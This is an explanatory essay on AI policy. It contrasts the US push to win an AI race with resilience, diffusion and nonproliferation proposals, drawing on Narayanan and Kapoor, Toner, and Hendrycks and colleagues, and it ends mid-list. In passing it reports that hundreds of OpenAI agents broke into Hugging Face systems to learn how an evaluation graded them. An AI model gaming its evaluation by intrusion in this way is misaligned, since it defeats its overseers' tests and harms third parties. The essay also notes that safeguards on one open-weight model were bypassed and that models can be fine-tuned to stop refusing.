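# Resilience and adoption policies as alternatives to an AI race

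## The race view and what its critics propose instead

An AI race is a contest between countries, in practice the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. The US government has made winning it an explicit aim. Some scholars and analysts think that aim is mistaken, or at least far too narrow. They would instead put public effort into resilience, which is a society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. They would also speed up diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first developers into wide and effective use. Examples include helping hospitals defend against hackers, keeping records of AI failures and teaching civil servants to use AI tools.

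An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by running the program on huge amounts of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given moment. Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights, and the developer cannot recall them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition, but people mostly use the term for AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI.

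### The race view

Holders of the race view believe that the first country to reach some level of advanced AI gains a decisive advantage, so getting there first should come before other aims. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). In the same speech, he rejected international control of AI and refused to stifle something he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He had already said in July that whoever wins the AI race will probably win, "period", and that the United States was ahead of China (Senate Democrats, 2026, *Transcript*).

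Official acts followed the UN speech within two weeks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaces the term "artificial intelligence". Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, "super intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). In early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

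Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, which is confusing because the older technical sense matters to the argument. A race to build a superintelligence has a finish line, but a race in AI generally may not. The government conflates the two on its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. It declares a race that it intends to win, then promises the economic and security rewards to whoever builds the largest "ecosystem", which is as much about size and customers as about being first.

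The strongest reason to think the leader in an AI race would gain a great deal is that its lead could compound. If AI became good enough at research, a country a few months ahead could use its models to build the next ones faster, and the gap would widen instead of closing. The same models could also improve weapons, intelligence work, hacking and industry at once, so a lead in AI would become a lead in most things a state cares about. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay hostile to this view, describes the view's supporters as expecting the winner to dominate practically all sectors and an American loss to hand the world order to Beijing.

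If an early lead in AI compounds into a permanent advantage, that advantage is worth so much that even a modest chance of losing it outweighs accidents, concentrated markets or annoyed allies. Someone can therefore be frightened of advanced AI and still want to build it quickly. But the case depends heavily on compounding. Without it, being first gives a head start, which is valuable but which rivals have often made up in the past.

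The idea also had commercial promoters. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the episode as part of a longer campaign by AI companies, which benefit from the idea of a race. Their interest is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't refute it. Alvin Graylin, a critic of current US strategy at the Asia Society, accepts that the competition with China and the risks are real.

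### Two policies that follow from it

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin says the race view has led Washington to a strategy of maximum acceleration and maximum denial of chips and technology to Beijing.

The most extreme form of acceleration is a crash programme, a state-backed drive to reach a technical goal before a rival does. The government supplies money, land, electricity and staff, or makes them easier to obtain, and lets other priorities wait. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The present American effort is looser, since companies pay for most of it, but it has some of the same elements. The government's list of initiatives includes a July 2025 order to speed up federal permits for data centres and the Genesis Mission of November 2025, which joins 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the national laboratories.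 The Genesis Mission is meant to apply AI to scientific problems, so critics of the race could include much of it in their own programme.

Denial is a form of nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control. In AI, nonproliferation covers any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful systems, such as export controls on advanced chips, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on releasing weights. Governments can use these policies against a rival state, or against terrorists and criminals who might use a capable model to attack a power grid or make a pathogen.

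Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have set out a plan to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, summarises it in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Governments would track where advanced chips are, developers would secure the weights of any model that could be seriously misused, and technical safeguards would stop models from helping attackers. People can support these measures without believing that the first country to reach AGI wins, and many do.

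People who hold the race view don't always want to withhold technology from other countries. In May 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, cited the need to win the race as a reason to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. The administration also wants allies to buy the full range of American AI technology, from chips to models. So people who hold the race view strongly tend to support nonproliferation, but not in every case, and they do so most consistently when the customer is China.

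### AI as normal technology

The best-known alternative comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their long essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They use the title phrase to describe AI today, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they argue that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

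The argument centres on a chain of separate steps. *Invention* is a new method, such as the large language model. *Innovation* turns the method into a product. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use the product, and *diffusion* is the wider social process through which use grows, often while firms, habits and laws change around it. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay, gives an example from programming. Language models were the invention and AI code editors were the product. The early adopters are individuals who use the editors to make simple apps, and the eventual adaptation might be extreme personalisation.

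Each step has its own limit on how fast it can go. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because it could play against itself at no risk. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers had to make each round of driving safe enough before trying a bigger one. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the gains from electricity hardly appeared in productivity figures. They came once factory owners had rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

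*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the pair's thesis as a causal claim. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and the long process leading to deployment gives individuals, firms and governments many places to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this even to AI that improves itself, which directly answers the compounding argument. Many of the limits on what an AI system can do lie outside the system, so a model that rewrites its own code still cannot speed up a drug trial or authorize itself to run a hospital ward.

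Critics of the race view also dispute the comparison with nuclear weapons. They think nuclear power is a closer match for accidents with civilian AI, and countries never raced over nuclear power the way they did over bombs. A badly run reactor mostly harms the country that runs it. Careless deployment of AI would also mostly hurt the country responsible, so governments have less reason to copy one another's recklessness.

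Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, a term many readers have misunderstood. They also apply it to electricity and the internet, so a normal technology can have large effects, and those effects can be hard to predict. They point out that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely forecast wave of AI election manipulation had not arrived when they wrote in 2025. They also say that the forecasts Daniel Kokotajlo made in 2021, before he co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, were eerily accurate about the technology but not about its social effects. The main argument for resilience is that institutions that cannot foresee AI's effects need to be good at reacting to them.

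The thesis has gaps, some of which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. They present it as their view of the median outcome, not as a certainty. They leave military AI out of their analysis of arms races because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. That is a big omission in a reply to the race view, since military power is much of what worries people who hold that view. In September 2026, after AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, they conceded a point close to the centre of the thesis. They wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model.

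### The critics and their agenda

*Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that, at the UN meeting where Trump spoke, President Alexander Stubb of Finland listed the choices as competing, cooperating or slowing down. Critics of the race view do not fit neatly into any of the three. Several want their country to compete hard, but at something other than building the most powerful model. The critics also disagree about what AI is.

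Toner accepts that AI may soon help attackers do enormous damage and that society is not ready for it. But she objects to trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce forever, which she expects to be ineffective and invasive. She supports short delays and wants governments to use the "adaptation buffer", her term for the period after people know a dangerous capability is coming but before it is widely available. She does not extend the argument to AI that escapes human control, where she is much less confident that adapting will work.

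Others start from national power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies why some countries get more out of new technologies than others. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on his work to argue that a country's capacity to spread innovations through its economy has a major effect on its growth and strength. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who write on defence and emerging technology, worry that Washington's fixation on AGI distracts it from putting existing AI to use. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) cites two analysts who made a similar case, contrasting China's steady progress and wide adoption, especially in robotics, with the American fascination with superintelligence. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, keep the language of racing but count at least five races with China, including those to innovate, to bring AI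 into the economy and to bring it into national security organisations.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their picture of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong". It nonetheless argues that their policy conclusions may still be correct, because slowing down defenders is more dangerous when the technology is this strange.

Critics of the race view propose a range of policies, though no single critic endorses all of them. Governments would harden likely targets of attack and get AI tools to the people who defend them. They would prepare for biological attacks and other emergencies, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. They would keep capable models widely available, including open-weight ones, so that a few companies do not control everyone's access. They would also collect reports of AI incidents and protect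 whistleblowers and outside researchers. Regulation would apply mainly where people use AI, sector by sector, with several regulators instead of one. Governments would use AI in public services and help the rest of the economy adopt it through training, open data and clear liability rules. Finally, they would build state capacity, meaning the staff, skills, data, money and procedures a government needs to carry out its decisions. All the other policies depend on this capacity, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that the United States is short of it.

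Narayanan and Kapoor classify most of their resilience measures as no-regret policies, which help whichever forecast proves right. They put open model releases, wide access for defenders and multiple regulators in a separate group of measures that should help if AI is normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control if it is not. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

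Kapoor and Narayanan now say that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. Toner says that if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, "I don't particularly like our chances". Most of the agenda consists of things that institutions do slowly, such as passing laws, training staff and replacing old software, so it is unclear how much of it would still work if AI capabilities arrived faster than those institutions could act.

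## The case for resilience over restricting access to AI

Governments usually have to decide how to respond to a new technology before anyone knows what harm it will cause. In *Resilience*, Arizona State University law scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017) sort the possible responses into risk analysis, precaution, liability and resilience.

Under risk analysis, regulators estimate the harm in advance and then limit it to an acceptable level. This works for something like a new chemical, which laboratories can test on cells and animals, but it works badly when data are scarce. Researchers using the same experiments on dioxins and furans, two families of toxic chemicals, have produced risk estimates up to 1,600 times apart because they made different assumptions. Precaution means holding the technology back until somebody shows that it is safe, which forgoes any good it would have done in the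 meantime. Liability makes those who cause harm pay for it afterwards. This puts pressure on manufacturers, but victims have to prove what injured them, and a bankrupt company cannot pay.

Marchant and Stevens illustrate resilience with a power company facing a severe storm. The company is more resilient if fewer households lose power or if it reconnects them faster. Some tools for resilience are procedural, such as rules that lapse unless lawmakers renew them, or monitoring of products after they go on sale. Others are stockpiles, backup systems and switches that disable a malfunctioning machine. Resilience is attractive because people can keep using the technology while governments respond to harms that have happened.

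Marchant and Stevens classify AI as a case for resilience. In 2017 they thought the danger of a superintelligence destroying humanity was too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up the benefits of AI. They classify the genetic modification of flu viruses as a case for precaution, because an escaped virus could cause an irreversible catastrophe, and they accept that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible. They did not have to classify an AI model that can help someone modify a flu virus, which fits both categories even though they call for opposite policies.

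Narayanan and Kapoor use this scheme in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay and choose resilience. They give some of the same reasons: nobody can work out most of AI's risks before people use it, and courts would struggle to say what caused a given harm. They also argue that governments need policies that don't depend on which experts are right, because experts' views of the future differ so much that evidence is unlikely to reconcile them.

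Narayanan and Kapoor argue that compromise between the two views often fails, because a policy that guards against one future can make the other worse. They also reject weighing each outcome by its probability, because nobody has a sound way to estimate the probabilities. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but estimates of AI catastrophe come from personal judgement and often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour no-regret policies, which are worth adopting whichever future arrives. They also want governments not to restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

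That second condition is less neutral than it looks, because leaving a dangerous capability unrestricted also depends on a disputed belief, that society could absorb the harm. The people exposed to the harm could reasonably reject that belief too.

### Four groups of policies

Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience broadly to include both limiting the damage when harm occurs and making harm less likely after a shock, such as the theft of a model's weights. They sort resilience policies into four groups.

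| Group | Examples | If AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | Supporting a free press and fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical experts in government, AI literacy | Still helps |
| Direct defences | Early warning systems, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, reporting of adverse events, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers | Still helps |
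| Spreading access and oversight | Open model releases, more competition, AI widely available for defence, several regulators instead of one | Could make AI harder to control |

The first three groups are the no-regret policies. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people with very different expectations of AI can agree on them, and that prospect is much of the agenda's appeal. For example, a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is better off whether the attacker is a teenager, a foreign state or an AI system acting on its own.

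The fourth group of policies involves a gamble, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit. Keeping an AI system to a few closely watched copies in few hands helps if the system itself might act against people, but spreading out both the models and the oversight helps if the danger is people using AI against each other or a few companies gaining too much power. Narayanan and Kapoor call this tension "inescapable". They are more worried about what people will do with AI, so they would still pursue the fourth group.

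The border between the groups is blurry, though. Encouraging software developers to adopt AI for defence is in the third group and making AI widely available for defence is in the fourth, but these are much the same policy at different scales. A government still has to decide how many defenders should get access and how powerful their models should be, and it can't decide either just from the no-regret label.

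Wider use of AI also creates more systems to defend, even if superintelligence never arrives. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than the country is learning to safeguard against the risks. Diffusion and resilience can therefore conflict within the same agenda.

### Where a defence acts

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for working out how policies would stop a particular harm. It breaks the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage.

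Policies aimed at the first two steps, such as nonproliferation, change what AI can do or who can get it. Bernardi and colleagues call these capability-modifying interventions. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and acts on the later steps. *Avoidance* makes the dangerous use harder or more costly, *defence* stops the use from causing the initial harm, and *remedy* limits the damage afterwards. Climate policy is divided in the same way between cutting emissions and building sea walls.

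Their example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends an employee a fake message tailored to that person. Suppose the criminal uses AI to write such messages to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal weapon designs and sell them to a foreign state.

- Avoidance: the company makes the names and contact details of its staff harder to find. Governments make punishment more likely.
- Defence: the company trains its staff to spot fake messages and installs software that warns about them. It lets only a few employees open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval.
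- Remedy: the company has planted false documents among the real ones, so the buyer can't trust what it gets. Governments try to stop engineers from going to work for the buyer, since stolen designs are hard to use without their know-how.

None of these measures requires any change to the AI model. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, using phishing to argue that the main defences against misuse have to lie outside the model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, because the criminal purpose exists only in the attacker's wider plan. The model must therefore either help thieves or refuse honest users too. Email filters and secure browsers face less of this problem, and they already work against human fraudsters.

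Bernardi and colleagues draw a milder conclusion. They want adaptation to complement limits on capabilities, and they recommend staged release, in which a company gradually widens access to a new model so that others have time to prepare. They make no claim about how well their example measures would work. Their framework helps people think of defences, but someone still has to test which ones are effective.

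Phishing is also an example that favours resilience, because each step offers several cheap measures, and if all of them fail the company has lost some files. Avoidance could still help a lot against an engineered pathogen, for instance through controls on dangerous materials. But defence would mean containing an outbreak, and remedy would mean treating the sick after many people had died. The later steps are worth much less when the initial harm spreads by itself. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, warning that some risks could do permanent damage if society leaves them unchecked even temporarily.

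### The case for restriction

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a similar group with expert AI help could do far worse, particularly with a pathogen, which copies itself and can spread faster than a cure can be found. The paper describes a related problem in power grids and water systems, where operators often leave software flaws unfixed for years because the equipment has to run without interruption or because the supplier has gone out of business.

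Hendrycks and colleagues propose a rule for any technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The technology should be spread widely if it favours defenders, and restricted if it favours attackers and the harm could be catastrophic. If it favours attackers but the harm would stay local, the right policy is open to debate. The rule is sensible, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to watch the balance between attack and defence in each field. But the two groups disagree about where that balance lies. Narayanan and Kapoor think tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, who can search their own systems first, while Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind the systems that nobody patches.

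The restrictions come in three layers. The first, compute security, means treating advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. The chips could also estimate their location from signal delays and shut down if someone moved them to the wrong country.

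The second layer, information security, protects model weights. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to keep the weights from terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but they think it implausible to keep them from a superpower. Trying would mean removing much of the foreign talent that American AI companies rely on, including the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of researchers at most of these companies. Hendrycks and colleagues also want an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

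The third layer covers models that the public reaches through a company's servers. Developers would filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for misuse, and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers could get fuller access by passing "know your customer" checks like those banks use. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be partly liable if their systems helped someone cause great harm. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer liability to licences for AI developers because good practice changes too fast for most agencies to follow.

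The customer checks weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about context. A request to a model may not show why someone wants help with a virus, but a company can find out whether that person works in a virology laboratory. The argument is stronger for persuasive emails, which almost anyone might want for innocent reasons, than for advice on making a virus more contagious.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not call for a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because they expect China to sabotage it or respond with its own. They also concede that nonproliferation is a temporary defence, meant to give governments time to build resilience.

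### Testing the objections

In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan first object to comparing AI with uranium. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They see no equivalent bottleneck in AI, since the main techniques are public.

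Chips are the closest thing to a bottleneck on access to AI. Few companies can make the best ones, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its benchmark performance. Restricting chips can therefore constrain anyone training a frontier model, but it is a much weaker constraint on someone running a model that another developer has already trained and released, because that takes far less hardware.

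Falling costs weaken the chip controls further. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen comparably. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3.

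How long a restriction stays useful depends on its purpose. If a government wants to stay ahead of a rival, chip controls can help for a long time because the frontier moves as the technology does. But a government trying to stop terrorists from getting expert help with a pathogen has to restrict a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach each year. Bernardi and colleagues make the same distinction when they say that limits on relative performance may stay feasible for longer than limits on absolute performance. Restrictions meant to prevent terrorism will therefore eventually stop working, even though terrorism is the better reason for having them.

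A temporary restriction can still be useful. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access could help in the short run, and they are fairly favorable to voluntary testing before release if it gives defenders time to prepare. Like supporters of restrictions, they expect restrictions to leak and want defences built in the meantime. The two sides disagree about how much to give up for the delay. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, and conclude that resilience is the urgent priority. But if defenders would use those months, the same estimate is a reason to protect them. The value of restrictions depends on how long this adaptation buffer lasts and what people do with it.

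Narayanan and Kapoor's third objection is that restriction concentrates the market. If thousands of products rely on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines running Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers also lose the deep access they need to study safety. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes narrower restrictions than this objection assumes. It would not require a licence to develop AI, and it would forbid open release only above a threshold of dangerous skill. But that ban may not stay narrow in practice. A model that is good at everything is good at virology too, and Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some leading models without safeguards already beat experts on numerous virology tests. If open models are only months behind the leading ones, a ban triggered by test scores would now cover many of the best open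 models. A ban triggered by proven help with real laboratory work would cover fewer, but it would be much harder for regulators to apply.

The last objection is that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. This isn't literally true, since the plan has three layers and the last has several layers of its own, but most of them can fail at once. Once a dangerous model's weights are public, nobody can vet customers, filter answers or close accounts, and a user with modest skills can train the model to stop refusing requests. Weights could become public through a theft, a leak or one developer's decision to release them in one permissive country. Resilience spreads the work across hospitals, software firms, DNA suppliers and many others, so one failure does less damage. But all those organisations have to act, and many are short of money and staff.

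Restricting access also does little about harm that begins inside companies permitted to build powerful models. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in to find out how an evaluation was grading them. OpenAI would have been on any list of approved developers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose containment and monitoring for such cases, but those measures control how a developer behaves, and a country could adopt them without limiting who may have AI.

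### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In May 2026 the American journalist Derek Thompson put the case for stronger government action to a wide audience in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). He calls Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing on AI he has seen, and accepts that the economy looks much as they would expect, with average growth and unemployment below 5 per cent. But he asks what happens if they are wrong, and contrasts AI with cars, which changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses.

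Thompson is most worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. AI models acquire abilities that their developers did not predict, and he thinks this sets AI apart even from earlier general-purpose technologies. In a passage that Kapoor and Narayanan quote in their reply, he says treating AI as abnormal "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

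Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about jobs depends on organisations adopting new technology slowly, but they begin their Knight First Amendment Institute reply by clarifying that an attacker does not have to wait for any organisation to adopt anything. Slow adoption therefore offers little protection against misuse. Their optimism about misuse depends on the balance between attack and defence, and on governments investing in resilience. Someone can accept their whole argument about the economy and still think they are wrong about bioterrorism, as Thompson does.

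Thompson leaves "extraordinary" vague, so they define it by three features. An extraordinary intervention restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened. It puts the burden on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that criminals misuse. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. A policy needn't have all three features, but the more it has, the stronger its justification should be. They regard export controls on chips as a modest intervention. Requiring government approval for every new model and restricting open weights would be near the extreme.

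They suspect that one would lead to the other as each restriction leaked, and they challenge supporters to say where they would stop. The challenge is fair, but *Superintelligence Strategy* had largely met it a year earlier. Among other limits, it would not license developers or try to make companies secure against superpowers, and it would ban open release only for models that could help make weapons of mass destruction. Governments may not keep to those limits, though.

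Kapoor and Narayanan also appeal to history. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. In the same era, the US government limited exports of encryption software, proposed encryption with built-in government access, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. As a counterexample, Kapoor and Narayanan mention that terrorism with dynamite helped bring about much wider government surveillance, which the country accepted.

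These precedents show that governments tend to restrict new technologies too broadly, and that the restrictions can harm the people who need protection. They are weaker evidence about a capability that could kill a great many people at once. A bomb built from online instructions does terrible damage in one place, and the police and lawmakers can learn from it before the next one. Encryption helped criminals hide but was not itself a weapon. In both cases, society could recover after finding out by trial and error that it had restricted too little. With a contagious pathogen, the first error might be the catastrophe, which is why Marchant and Stevens treat flu research as a case for precaution. Precaution has precedents too. Hendrycks and colleagues note that scientists do not openly share methods for making various bioweapons, and that governments vet and monitor the people who have access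 to them.

Greater danger gives a government better reasons to restrict a technology, but it doesn't make the restriction easier to enforce. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that a biological attack takes more than information. The attacker needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill, and governments can intervene at each of those points. Among other measures, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Yet screening happens before any harm has occurred and burdens companies and customers who have done nothing wrong, so it has two of the three features they use to identify an extraordinary intervention. They evidently accept some precaution when the danger is grave and the burden is small.

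By that standard, safeguards on hosted models look acceptable too. A company that refuses to help a stranger modify a virus is acting much like a DNA supplier that turns down a suspicious order. Open weights are harder to judge, because a ban has much greater downsides and a mistaken release can't be undone. A government that wants to ban them above some level of capability needs every country with a capable developer to agree. If it decides to allow them, it needs its DNA screening and outbreak detection working before the release.

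## How much time defenders get before a capability spreads

Toner suggests using the adaptation buffer, the time between the first clear warning of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, for large projects. Examples include building systems that detect outbreaks earlier and helping power and water companies rework their security. Whether they can succeed depends on how long the buffer lasts and how long the work takes.

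### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Training the best models keeps getting more expensive because developers use more computing power for each new one, even though any given level of capability gets cheaper to reach.

Both trends appear in data from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) lists the computation used to train each model. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-V3, which scored higher on the index than GPT-4 with less than a sixth of the training computation. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took roughly 24 times as much computation as GPT-4, by an estimate that Epoch labels speculative.

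Running a model gets cheaper too. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute compared prices on hacking tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. The comparison covers only tasks that both models solved every time, so the saving may be smaller on harder ones. Toner wrote that something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. A 2025 finding listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the delay at a year or less.

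Because of these opposite trends, Toner separates two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers whichever models are most advanced at the time. For example, a government that wants to know how close companies are to AGI only has to watch the few that can afford the largest clusters. A fixed-capability target is one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid or make smallpox in a garage.

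Restricting a fixed capability becomes more and more invasive, which Toner illustrates by imagining that bomb makers needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would start by checking a few enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

### Adding up the buffer

Toner does not write a formula, but her buffer is the sum of two periods:

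*B = F + L*

*F* is the forecast lead time, from the first clear warning of a capability to its first demonstration. *L* is the lag between that demonstration and wide availability. A defence that takes time *D* to deploy will be ready in time only if *D* is no longer than *F* + *L*. *D* includes the months people spend arguing about the defence and finding money for it.

Better forecasting lengthens *F*. Toner praises AI companies for running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, such as making a bioweapon. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner considered that forecast clear enough to start work on defences.

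With hacking, the official warning came later. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that use software flaws to break in) from start to finish on its own. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a call to action in late June, as Uren reported in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar skills from the Chinese company Z.ai, followed about two months later. An organisation that waited for the agencies before acting had lost roughly half the time between the two models, and had no time to prepare before the first one appeared.

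Short, targeted delays lengthen *L*. Toner supports the existing practice of keeping frontier models private for a while, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), though someone still has to fix them. On 14 August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would also hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards and gave some security firms early access.

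The two-week delay did little to improve the safeguards on Z.ai's model. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic bypassed them in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts using simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the result is not surprising for an open-weight model. The delay probably helped the security firms more.

Toner acknowledges that things could go wrong even with a single threat. Critical infrastructure could prove very hard to overhaul, or somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 is a mild example of the second problem. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the extra training a developer does after the main run. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, which means that much of what went into a strong hacking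 model was available before anyone had seen the result. Few groups could have done Z.ai's post-training, but a defender who measured the available time from GLM-5.3's release would have started counting too late.

The formula also assumes that harm begins when a capability spreads. If a model escapes its developer's control during testing, *L* is zero. Toner excludes that danger because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

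### How far behind open models are

Nobody can measure *F* until a forecast has come true, but several groups have estimated *L* by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a general index. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

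The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares models on a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking and security. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

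On Epoch's scale, GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview, although Anthropic's researchers describe the two as similar threats. Whether GLM-5.3 has caught up depends a lot on the task. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it slightly beat Anthropic's later Mythos 5 on a test of finding known flaws, but scored 54 per cent to Mythos 5's 78 on a test of building exploits, the more important result for someone who defends software against them.

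Three other choices change the number:

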